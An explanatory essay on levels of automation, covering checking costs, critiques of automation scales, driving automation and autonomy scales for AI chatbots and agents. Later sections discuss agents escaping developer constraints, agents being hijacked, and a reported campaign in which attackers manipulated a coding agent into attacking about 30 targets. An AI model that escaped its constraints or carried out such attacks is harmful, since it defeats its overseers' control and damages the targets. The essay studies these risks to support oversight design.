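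Error rates also differ between cases. Suppose 90 percent of claims come from people with steady jobs, and the software gets 0.1 percent of these wrong. The other 10 percent come from people with irregular incomes, and it gets 5.1 percent of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.6 percent, so an office that treats every claim alike would choose stage 3 and gain $1.58 per claim. If it instead sorted the claims, using stage 4 for steady incomes and deciding the rest by hand, it would gain about $4.67 per claim. The sorting has to be accurate, though, because the office loses about $35 on average for each irregular claim it sends to stage 4 by mistake.

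The error rate can also change after the office measures it. Tan and colleagues describe automation whose reliability declines without any signal, so operators have to infer the decline from scattered mistakes. If the rules on rent changed and the software's error rate rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, stage 4 would go from gaining $5.19 per claim to losing $2.06, and caseworkers might see no difference on their screens.

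A caseworker and the software may also make the same mistakes, for instance because both rely on an out-of-date record. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the square of their joint *d′* cannot exceed the sum of the squares of their separate scores. If each has a *d′* of 2, each alone would be right about 84 percent of the time when the two kinds of case are equally common and the two kinds of error equally likely. Together they could be right about 92 percent of the time, but only if their evidence is independent. If they always made the same mistakes, they would stay at 84 percent.

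The office therefore has to measure *r* on the kinds of errors its software makes. Planted errors can give a misleading *r* if they are easier to spot than real ones. If caseworkers using stage 2 software caught 90 percent of planted errors but only 60 percent of real ones, at an error rate of 1 percent the office would expect to gain $0.98 per claim but would lose about $2.

Errors can also come in clusters. A faulty update might produce 60 wrong decisions in one day instead of 60 over a year. The average loss would be the same if caseworkers caught the same share of errors in both cases. But with a cluster, they might notice the pattern and reverse all 60 decisions, or they might have too many to check.

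### The cost of checking

The share of errors that people catch also changes, because operators tend to check less as automation becomes more reliable. Suppose the office improves its stage 2 software so that the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, and the share caught falls from 90 to 20 percent. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors fall only from 10 to 8 per 10,000 claims. If the error rate had only halved and the share caught had still fallen to 20 percent, uncaught errors would have risen to 40.

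Checking less is sometimes sensible. Sheridan and Nadler observe that if a system is very reliable and its failure would do little harm, as with home heating, nobody gains by watching it before it has visibly failed. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what each extra check adds. In Gan and Gan's detection model, every inspection adds the same amount of evidence, but sensitivity (*d′*) rises only with the square root of the total evidence. If one inspection catches half of all errors while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of correct work, and there is no other evidence, further inspections have the following effect.

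| Inspections per claim | Share of errors caught | Loss avoided by the last inspection if *p* is 1% | Loss avoided by the last inspection if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 75% | $2.52 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 89% | $1.34 | $0.13 |
| 4 | 95% | $0.64 | $0.06 |

If each inspection takes $1 of staff time, the office should pay for three when the error rate is 1 percent and for none when it is 0.1 percent. This calculation probably overstates the value of repeated checks, since a person who checks the same claim twice may miss the same error both times. It also leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting correct work.

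Checking costs can change which stage is best. Suppose the savings in the rent example don't account for the time spent checking, which costs $1 per claim at stage 2, $0.30 at stage 3 and $0.10 at stage 4. The thorough checking that made stage 2 safe then uses up half of its savings. Stage 4 is now best up to an error rate of 0.55 percent, stage 3 from 0.55 to 0.89 percent, and stage 2 only from 0.89 to 0.98 percent. Above 0.98 percent, the office does better by hand.

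The cost also depends on whose time the checking takes. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of firms in which workers handle routine problems and pass difficult ones to experts. In the model, AI can take over tasks or assist people at either level. Its error rate does not necessarily fall as it becomes able to do more tasks, and checking and correcting its output takes workers' or experts' time. Workers can check only what they understand, because the AI's errors look like correct answers to anyone without the relevant knowledge.

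When AI takes over the workers' tasks in this model, the firm does best with fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who check the output and pass fewer problems to the experts. When AI assists the workers instead, the firm can hire people who know less. This suggests an office should not treat *B* and *r* as independent. An office that moved to stage 4 and replaced its caseworkers with cheaper, less experienced staff would save more on each correct claim but probably catch fewer errors.

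The model also predicts that as AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises, so a firm that cuts its senior staff early could run short of people to handle exceptions. These results are theoretical. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) of firms that adopted generative AI. Those firms reduced junior employment by about 9 to 10 percent within six quarters, while senior employment hardly changed. This finding is consistent with the model, but it does not show that the cost of checking caused the drop in junior employment.

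### Rare disasters and other people's losses

A single value for *C* can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose most uncaught errors cost $1,000, but one in 10,000 leads to a court case that costs the office $50 million. The average loss is then about $6,000, and stage 4 is the best choice only if the error rate is below about 0.08 percent. At that error rate the office would expect such a case about once in 15 million claims, so its own records would almost certainly not contain one.

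If nobody can put a limit on the possible loss, an average may be meaningless. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One possibility is to set the worst outcome the office will accept and rule out any design that could do worse, however well it does on average. The office might let the software approve claims by itself but never refuse them, because a wrong approval costs only the payment, while a wrong refusal could end in eviction.

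Adding gains and losses together also hides who receives them. The office saves staff time, but a family whose claim it wrongly refuses may be unable to pay the rent. Suppose only a quarter of the loss comes back to the office through complaints and corrections, so that it counts $250 for each uncaught error instead of $1,000. At an error rate of 1 percent, stage 4 appears to gain $3.94 per claim, although the office and the claimants together lose $2.06. Counting only its own gains and losses, the office would prefer stage 4 until the error rate reached almost 2 percent, but above 0.74 percent stage 4 is worse than manual work for the office and claimants combined. If the office had to compensate claimants in full, its calculation would match the total.

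The operator's incentives can also differ from the organization's. The milk plant does best if its operator follows every alert, but if managers punish him when he follows a rare wrong alert, he has a reason to inspect every container, at 750 shekels per inspection.

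## Whether one scale is enough

The rent office could compare three versions of its software because each took over one more stage than the last. Real systems rarely differ in such a regular way. Critics dispute four ideas behind automation scales: that more machine control means less human control, that designers can divide a task cleanly between person and machine, that a system's level of automation predicts performance well enough to guide its design, and that designers should move up the scale one level at a time.

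### Control and automation as separate dimensions

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, each step up shifts authority from the operator to the computer. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this has misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

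A phone camera is one of his examples. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the person chooses what to photograph and sees the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend standing behind it, the person can touch the friend's face on the screen to refocus.

Shneiderman also sketches four designs for a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients.

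| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Little patient control | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times. | Software sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |
| Much patient control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and the device blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose and explains any limit. |

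The last design has a clear advantage over full automation, because sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels. But the patient and the software mostly control different things. The patient decides when to ask for medication, and the software determines how much to give. If the patient wants more than the software allows, the software's limit applies. When two parties conflict over the same decision, one has to override the other, and the trade-off in the older scale applies again.

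Shneiderman lists anti-lock brakes among devices with high automation and low human control, because nobody could intervene in time, but also among his examples of combining automation with control. Both descriptions are reasonable because they refer to different decisions. The driver decides when to brake, and the computer adjusts the brake pressure many times a second. A profile that rates each function separately can record this division without a second dimension.

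The Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence for his view. Its flight control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. If Boeing had described MCAS in the manual and trained pilots to override it, the software would have been just as automated, but pilots would have had more control over it. So the amount of automation does not determine the amount of control, even within one function. It is uncertain how much a designer can gain this way, because Shneiderman compares designs by argument, not experiment, and says researchers still need objective measures of both automation and control.

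### What joint work requires

A level of automation also gives little information about how two parties work together. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, complain that most approaches to human-machine cooperation use levels of autonomy to judge the machine and divide up the tasks. With Paul Feltovich, they start instead from interdependence, or how each party's work depends on the other's, and ask what each can observe, predict and direct. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had similarly proposed that users should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to steer it.

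To illustrate the approach with the underwater arm that closes a leaking valve, suppose the operator pilots the vehicle and the software moves the arm.

| | What the operator needs | What the arm's software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A view of the arm and its grip | A signal that the operator is at the controls |
| Predict | The path the arm will take to the valve | The vehicle's next movement |
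| Direct | A way to stop the arm or change its path | A way to ask the operator to hold the vehicle still |

The two tasks are nominally separate, but if the vehicle drifts, the arm misses the valve. Two arms that wait for approval are both at level 5, even if one displays its planned path and lets the operator redraw it, while the other displays only "Close valve 7?" with a yes and a no. If a pipe is in the way, the first operator can send the arm around it, while the second may not find out until the arm hits the pipe.

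Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had begun with strict definitions of automation levels in the cockpit. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the airlines concluded that no single scale of levels existed. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

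Jamieson and Skraaning had similar trouble when they worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation about whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest. Nor did they find any about whether one crew member should interact with the automation or everyone should share that work.

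Thinking in terms of interdependence gives designers a list of things to provide. Evidence that transparent automation reduces the harm from failures supports one of them, letting people observe what the automation is doing. But the list doesn't rank the items by importance or show whether a project can afford them all, so designers would still have to test the arm with and without the path display.

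A 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was harsher. Shneiderman quotes it as calling levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to examine misconceptions about autonomous systems in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

Planning by level can leave a team unprepared for a robot that is less autonomous than intended. Shneiderman attributes to the roboticist Robin Murphy, a lead author on the board's report, the rule that any robot sent into real use will fall short of its intended level of autonomy, and that people will then lack the means to coordinate with it. A team that plans for an arm at level 8, for instance, has little reason to build a good approval screen. If the arm turns out to need approval, the operator has to manage with whatever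 screen the team can add late in the project. Murphy's rule generalizes from experience and surely has exceptions, but planning for the shortfall takes little effort.

### Predicting performance from a level

Some of the sharpest doubts came from David Kaber, who had built a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley. In 2018 a journal published his article with replies from other researchers. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber listed these criticisms: designers should never use some of the levels, a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and levels may not address the right design question. He also worried that experiments on the same scale gave inconsistent results.

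Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the scales because they were handy and he knew of nothing better. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) proposed adding detail to each level by describing how people's performance, workload and situation awareness respond, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns. The degree of automation is already one such simplification. According to Kaber, Wickens wanted the changes to explain why people's responses sometimes jump between levels instead of changing gradually. A jump at the boundary between analysis and decision would be an example, although the evidence for that boundary is limited.

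Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear experiments had made them skeptical, doubted that more detail would improve the predictions. They cited a 1985 warning that designers would need large amounts of human performance data that would probably never exist. A rough count supports them. If each of the four stages can have no automation, a little or a lot, there are 81 possible profiles, but the 2014 meta-analysis had only 18 experiments. A finer scale would have even less evidence for each profile, while a coarser one would group systems that affect people differently.

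Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, was pessimistic for another reason. He argued in the same issue that dividing work between people and machines may never become a science, and that people will continue to design large systems mostly through experience, art, and trial and error.

Wickens has the better case on one point, because a designer would be unwise to ignore the evidence that more automation tends to improve routine performance. But knowing the direction of an effect is often not enough to settle a design. The rent office needed to know how many errors its caseworkers would catch, and it could not have learned that from a level of automation. Kaber's later proposal fits this evidence. He would use a scale in the first phase of a project to lay out possible divisions of work, then turn to other methods and prototype tests.

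### Climbing the scale one step at a time

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), MIT economist David Autor and Google executive James Manyika argue against automating part of a job now and the rest later, even if full automation is the eventual goal. They compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is not a first step toward jumping all the way across. They argue that a tool built to replace an expert is usually a poor aid for the expert who still has to catch its mistakes.

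Autor and Manyika's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, as designed. The crew, who had little recent practice flying by hand, faced at least 19 warnings and inconsistent readings, and put a working aircraft into a fatal stall. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Pilots who use one keep their hands on the controls, so they don't have to take over suddenly if it fails. Airlines report fewer tail strikes and burst tires with these displays than with automatic landing, but Autor and Manyika give no figures, and crews may use the two systems in different weather.

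Autor and Manyika also describe an experiment in which radiologists used diagnostic software that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. The doctors often overrode the software when its confidence was high and followed it when its confidence was low. Autor and Manyika write that accuracy declined, but in the sentence they quote, the researchers say only that it did not improve on average.

Autor and Manyika object to automation that takes over a whole job when it can do only part of it. They do not oppose full automation where it works, and they think it would be ridiculous to collaborate with an elevator or an automatic transmission.

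The best reply is that introducing automation in stages gives designers evidence they cannot get any other way. Serious failures are rare, and engineers cannot think up every unusual situation in a laboratory. Shneiderman makes a version of this argument about cars. Manufacturers began with anti-lock brakes and cruise control, then added lane control, parking assistance and automatic braking. At each step they could find and fix faults while a driver was still at the wheel. On this view, a partial system is more like a section of a bridge, which engineers can test before building the next one.

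### The levels of driving automation

Driving is a good test of these arguments because the industry has an official scale, and millions of people use systems near the middle of it. The engineering society SAE publishes the scale, which has six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who steps in if the car cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Leaves steering and speed to the driver | Driver | Driver |
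| 1. Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2. Partial automation | Steers and controls speed in some conditions | Driver | Driver |
| 3. Conditional automation | Drives itself in some conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4. High automation | Drives itself in certain areas and weather | Car | Car |
| 5. Full automation | Drives itself wherever a person could | Car | Car |

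Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the levels excluded automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although both can briefly take over part of the driving. A car with excellent emergency braking could therefore rank no higher than a car with none.

The middle levels are the difficult ones for people. At level 1 the driver still does part of the driving, which gives her a reason to look at the road. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and her job is to watch for mistakes that it seldom makes. The technology is not good enough to work without her, so she has the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about.

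Level 3 allows the driver to stop watching the road but requires her to take over when the car alerts her. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, so a driver who needs ten seconds to put down her phone and understand the traffic needs the alert well in advance. If she does not respond and the system then switches itself off, nobody is driving. Kaber thought that people should do more at level 3 than SAE's definition requires, including monitoring both the road and the system. That would keep the driver better prepared, but it would remove most of the difference between levels 2 and 3.

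### Workload and attention under partial automation

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared manual driving with level 2 (partial) automation. About half took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher under partial automation.

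| Outcome | Groups of drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, such as using a phone | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks on real roads only | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Side tasks in simulators only | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

Workload did not fall with partial automation, even though the car steered and controlled its speed. Supervising the car seems to take about as much mental effort as driving it. The result depends partly on how researchers measure workload. When people had a side task in both conditions, they rated partial automation as clearly less demanding than manual driving, but reactions in detection tests were slightly slower with partial automation, which could mean either more workload or boredom.

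The firmest finding is that drivers looked away from the road more under partial automation. The result did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies with positive results. The evidence on side tasks is weaker because it comes mostly from three groups in simulators and shows signs of publication bias.

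Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around because supervising bores them, but none of their analyses tested this. In two of the studies, only drivers with experience of partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. If drivers relax as they get used to the system, trials with beginners will underestimate the problem. Only one of the studies also let drivers choose when to use the automation, and they did fewer side tasks when they chose than when researchers told them which mode to use.

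None of this shows that partial automation causes more crashes. The meta-analysis did not measure crashes, and although looking away is dangerous, the car may prevent mistakes that a distracted driver would have made when driving manually. Vasta and Biondi also excluded level 3, partly because they could find only one comparison on real roads.

### When the halfway point is worse than either end

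Kaber describes how automating driving gradually could make it more dangerous for a time. Early automation handles simple, frequent hazards, so drivers get less practice but remain responsible for harder hazards until the next generation of automation can handle them. The danger grows if drivers' skills fade faster than the automation improves.

An invented calculation shows how this depends on the two rates. Suppose drivers now fail to handle 5 percent of the harder hazards. Each year automation takes over another 10 percent of these hazards and handles them perfectly, while drivers' failure rate on the rest rises by 3 percentage points. After *t* years the share that ends badly is

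$$(1 - 0.10t)(0.05 + 0.03t)$$

This share rises from 5 percent to 10 percent in year 5, does not drop below its starting point until after year 8, and reaches zero in year 10. A manufacturer that stopped halfway would be at almost the worst point, as the canyon image suggests. But if the drivers' failure rate rose by less than half a percentage point a year, the share would fall from the beginning, so every step would be an improvement. Autor and Manyika's claim is therefore true of some jobs but not others, depending on how quickly people lose the ability to step in.

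Evidence from a partly automated stage can also mislead. Suppose a level 2 car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99 percent of these mistakes. That leaves one uncorrected mistake per million miles. If the manufacturer then removed the driver, the rate would be 100 times higher. To learn how good the software is, the manufacturer has to record each time a driver intervenes and work out what the car would have done otherwise. It could also run the next version in the background while a person drives and compare what the software would have done with what the driver did, which doesn't require anyone to supervise the software.

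A company can also advance in stages by automating all of the driving in a small area and then enlarging the area, rather than automating more of the driving everywhere. Autor and Manyika note that autonomous taxis already operate in some cities. With this approach, the company still learns from each stage but doesn't rely on a passenger to watch the road. It does have to know the limits of what the software can handle and keep the car within them.

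### What a level can describe

These objections weaken the scale as a theory of performance and as a plan for development, but much less as a description of who does what. A driver needs to know whether her car is operating at level 2 or level 3 because that determines whether she has to watch the road. It is just as useful for an operator to know whether a system waits for approval or acts unless vetoed.

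Such a description is useful only if it is specific. "Level 2" applies to a car only while the system is on and conditions are suitable, and the same car may be at level 0 a minute later. Neelam Naikar, in one of the replies to Kaber, adds that a level describes who does a task and not who could do it, which matters when people and machines have to cover for each other. For the underwater arm, a designer would have to state that the software moves the arm after approval, that the operator can stop it halfway, and that nobody else can close the valve if the arm jams.

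## Where chatbots and AI agents fall on the scale

Most current AI assistants run on a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot answers in conversation and leaves any action to the user. An AI agent can also carry out steps itself, using tools such as a web browser or access to a company's records. Companies define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI emphasizes independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

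The four stages describe a product more precisely than either word. Suppose the doctor whose patient has high potassium can use any of these:

- A search tool finds the patient's results and prescriptions (stage 1). The doctor does everything else.
- A summarizing chatbot also names spironolactone as the probable cause (stages 1 and 2). The doctor chooses the treatment.
- An advising chatbot also recommends stopping the drug (stages 1 to 3). The doctor decides whether to follow the advice and changes the prescription.
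- An agent with access to the prescription system can also cancel the drug (all four stages). The doctor has to check what it does.

The first three products leave the patient's treatment unchanged until the doctor changes it, but the agent can change it while she is busy elsewhere, unless the hospital requires her approval first.

### Several stages in one reply

Real chatbots seldom fit just one of these descriptions. If the doctor asks what to do about her patient, a chatbot might reply, "Stop spironolactone, because it has raised his potassium to 6.2." To produce that sentence, the software selected two facts from a long record, inferred a cause and chose a treatment, but the doctor sees only the advice.

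If the advice is wrong, she can't tell from the sentence whether the software missed a fact, identified the wrong drug as the cause or chose the wrong treatment. Separate tools for each stage would have shown her the results before the diagnosis and the diagnosis before the recommendation, giving her more chances to notice a problem.

In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue that designers often automate people's analysis when they mean only to support it. Someone who receives a recommendation with an explanation starts from the answer and works backward to see whether it makes sense, which can bias their judgment. Designers can make people commit to their own answer first, but people must still make sense of an analysis they took no part in.

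Holmberg and colleagues describe software that makes no recommendations. One kind presents evidence for and against several explanations, and another only asks questions that prompt the person to think. In the potassium case, a chatbot could set out the evidence for spironolactone, another drug and a damaged sample as possible causes, and let the doctor weigh it. They ran no experiment, so their paper gives a reason to try such designs but no evidence that they work.

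The doctor can also separate the stages herself by asking first for the results, then the possible causes, then the options, although the chatbot still chooses which results she sees.

### Scales written for AI

Researchers have written several new scales for AI, which rank different things. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) has one scale for how well and how broadly a system performs and another for its autonomy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people or better.) The autonomy scale ranks styles of interaction between people and AI, and the paper names new risks at each level.

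| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Existing risks only |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Grammar checker | Loss of skill; disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing a set of documents | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
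| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | AI-driven scientific discovery | Widespread boredom; mass loss of jobs; a declining sense that humans are special |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistant (none existed in 2023) | Goals that conflict with people's; concentration of power |

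Morris and colleagues assigned these risks by judgment rather than measurement. The risks presumably accumulate from one level to the next, since people can trust an agent too much, as they can a consultant. Many of the risks concern society as a whole, so the table is little help to a hospital deciding whether to move from level 2 to level 4.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

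| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans the work and makes every decision |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, and takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Does the work and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but cannot take over |
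| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on a consequential step | Supplies what is missing and approves or rejects the step |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The same model can work at all five levels, which makes the scale useful to designers. They still face difficult choices within each level. At level 4, for example, Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving everything without looking.

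*Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes a third scale, made up of six ways for employees and a chatbot to share the work of answering customers. Its example is a patient who wants to know how to prepare for surgery.

1. An employee answers, and a chatbot later checks a sample of the conversations for mistakes.
2. An employee answers, and a chatbot warns of mistakes during the conversation, such as a failure to mention that the patient won't be able to drive home.
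3. The chatbot proposes a few options, and an employee picks one and explains it to the patient.
4. The chatbot drafts one answer, which an employee edits and sends.
5. The chatbot answers under an employee's supervision. In the surgery example, the employee approves each message before the patient sees it.
6. The chatbot answers alone, and managers check some of the conversations afterwards.

Meincke and Terwiesch add that an organization can mix these arrangements. It might keep risky questions with employees and let the chatbot handle simple, frequent ones.

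### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls what a program does next. In a "simple processor", the program just displays the model's output. In a "router", the model chooses between two paths that a programmer has written. In a "tool call", the model chooses a tool and the instructions to give it. In a "multi-step agent", the model also chooses which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

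They argue that risk to people grows as users give up control. Language models produce false statements that look correct. If the program only displays the model's output, a person may catch the mistake before acting on it. If the model chooses tools, the mistake can lead directly to a wrong action, and any later steps build on it. Agents connected to more systems can also do more damage, by accident or because an attacker has hijacked them. For example, an agent that can make purchases from a bank account could empty it.

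The last step on their scale removes developers' control over what code the agent can run. Before that step, developers can block the agent from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might do things that no developer thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy, because people get more help with less effort. But they find no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend keeping some human control.

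Mitchell and colleagues discuss the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Supporters also expect AGI to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and some think AGI would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too.

The paper reviews research and product descriptions, organized around 14 values such as privacy and accuracy, but does not measure harm at different levels of autonomy. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. This example supports keeping a person between analysis and action when the action is irreversible. It is weaker support for the claim that every increase in autonomy adds risk, since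 an automatic brake can make a car safer.

Risk also depends on how capable the system is. Morris and colleagues expect more capable AI to make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks but bring other dangers. Feng and colleagues think the risks of their level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as when an agent works in a sealed simulation or when the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

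Much of the disagreement depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues apply the term in their text to systems that write and run code beyond predefined constraints, but the top level of their table requires only that the model creates and runs new code. Many coding agents already do that, often in a restricted test environment with a person approving the changes. The argument is persuasive for agents that can escape their constraints, but much less persuasive for agents that write code within them.

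### Where the scales do not line up

The table below places the doctor's products on each scale, with the agent in two versions. The matches are approximate.

| Product | Stages | Sheridan and Verplank's level | Interaction style | User's role | Control of the program | Customer-service arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 1 | No clear match | 1. Tool | 1. Operator | Simple processor | None |
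| Summarizing chatbot | 1–2 | No clear match | 2. Consultant | 1. Operator | Simple processor | None |
| Advising chatbot | 1–3 | 4 | 2. Consultant | 1. Operator | Simple processor | 4 |
| Agent that asks before it cancels a drug | 1–4 | 5 | 4. Expert | 4. Approver | Multi-step agent | 5 |
| Agent that cancels the drug and reports it | 1–4 | 7 | 5. Agent | 5. Observer | Multi-step agent | 6 |

The labels can cause confusion because their meanings differ between scales. "Consultant" refers to the AI on one scale and the user on another. A "level 5" machine may need approval for everything or for nothing, depending on the scale.

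The search tool and the advising chatbot rank the same in two of the columns because neither takes any action. But they affect the doctor's judgment very differently, and only the stages show this clearly. The ranking by control of the program also puts both agents in the same place, although one can change a patient's treatment without asking.

Sheridan and Verplank's levels cover approval and notification well, but none describes a machine that asks what the user prefers and then continues, as an agent does when the user acts as a consultant. They also don't describe a user and a machine that swap tasks as they work. In these cases, a designer can only assign a level to each action separately.

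The customer-service arrangements differ most from the older scale. In the first two, the machine checks the person's work. The fourth and fifth can both require an employee to approve each message, so they can share a level on that scale. But each message may get less attention in the fifth, because one employee may supervise several chatbots at once.

Customer service also involves a third party, the customer. When a hospital's chatbot tells a patient not to eat after midnight, the hospital has automated the action of sending the answer, but the patient receives advice that she can follow or ignore. A full description of the automation therefore has to state whose work the machine has taken over.

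### What a system can do and what it may do

A system's capability is what it can do, while its autonomy is what the person or organization deploying it allows it to do without human involvement. Morris and colleagues write that greater capability makes new styles of interaction possible but does not determine which one people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a person may still want to drive in order to learn, take a driving test or enjoy it.

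An agent's ability doesn't determine how much autonomy it has. A hospital could make an excellent agent ask for approval before every step, or let a mediocre one send appointment reminders unsupervised. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same distinction to research software, using six levels that describe how much people intervene in the work rather than how intelligent the software is.

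Other writers use "autonomy" to mean the capability itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines it as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision. By that definition, the excellent agent is highly autonomous even when the hospital makes it ask before every step.

Feng and colleagues argue for separating autonomy from capability, but the test they propose conflates them. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until the agent succeeds. This shows how much help the agent needs, which is a measure of capability. To measure autonomy as they define it, an evaluator would have to check whether the agent stops where its deployer told it to.

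Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* that an AI model should become autonomous at a task only after it has achieved mastery, meaning that it is undisputedly better than human experts. Chess programs meet this standard. Mastery is harder to establish in medicine, where experts may disagree about which errors matter most. The rule is sensible for dangerous work but too strict for appointment reminders, where mistakes do little harm. Mastery may also not be enough to justify autonomy. In the rent office, the best stage depended on the harm an error would do and the chance of catching it, not on whether the software was better than a caseworker.

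An agent's access to tools and systems is separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. A hospital can enforce an agent's permissions by limiting its access. Telling the agent not to cancel drugs without approval works only if the agent follows the instruction. It is safer to have the prescription system reject any cancellation that lacks a doctor's signature, because this blocks unapproved cancellations even when the agent makes a mistake.

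Requiring an agent to have permission to act offers little protection when the person or group deploying it intends harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 targets, and the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. The attackers chose how much to supervise it. In such a case, harm depends mainly on what the system can do and how well its developer prevents misuse.

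### An agent that decides when to ask

Some agents are allowed to decide when they need to hand control back to a person. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) places these agents at the third of five levels above no autonomy. Level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is similar in that the machine decides whether to inform the operator, but no level on that scale lets the machine decide whether to ask the operator.

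Suppose a hospital tells its agent to ask a doctor before making any consequential change to a prescription. The agent handles 1,000 changes a month, and doctors would consider 50 of them consequential. If it recognizes 90 percent of these, it asks about 45 and makes the other five without asking. If it also asks about 10 percent of the 950 routine changes, doctors receive 140 requests a month, of which 95 are unnecessary. A more cautious agent might miss only one consequential change but ask about 30 percent of the routine ones, so doctors would receive 334 requests a month.

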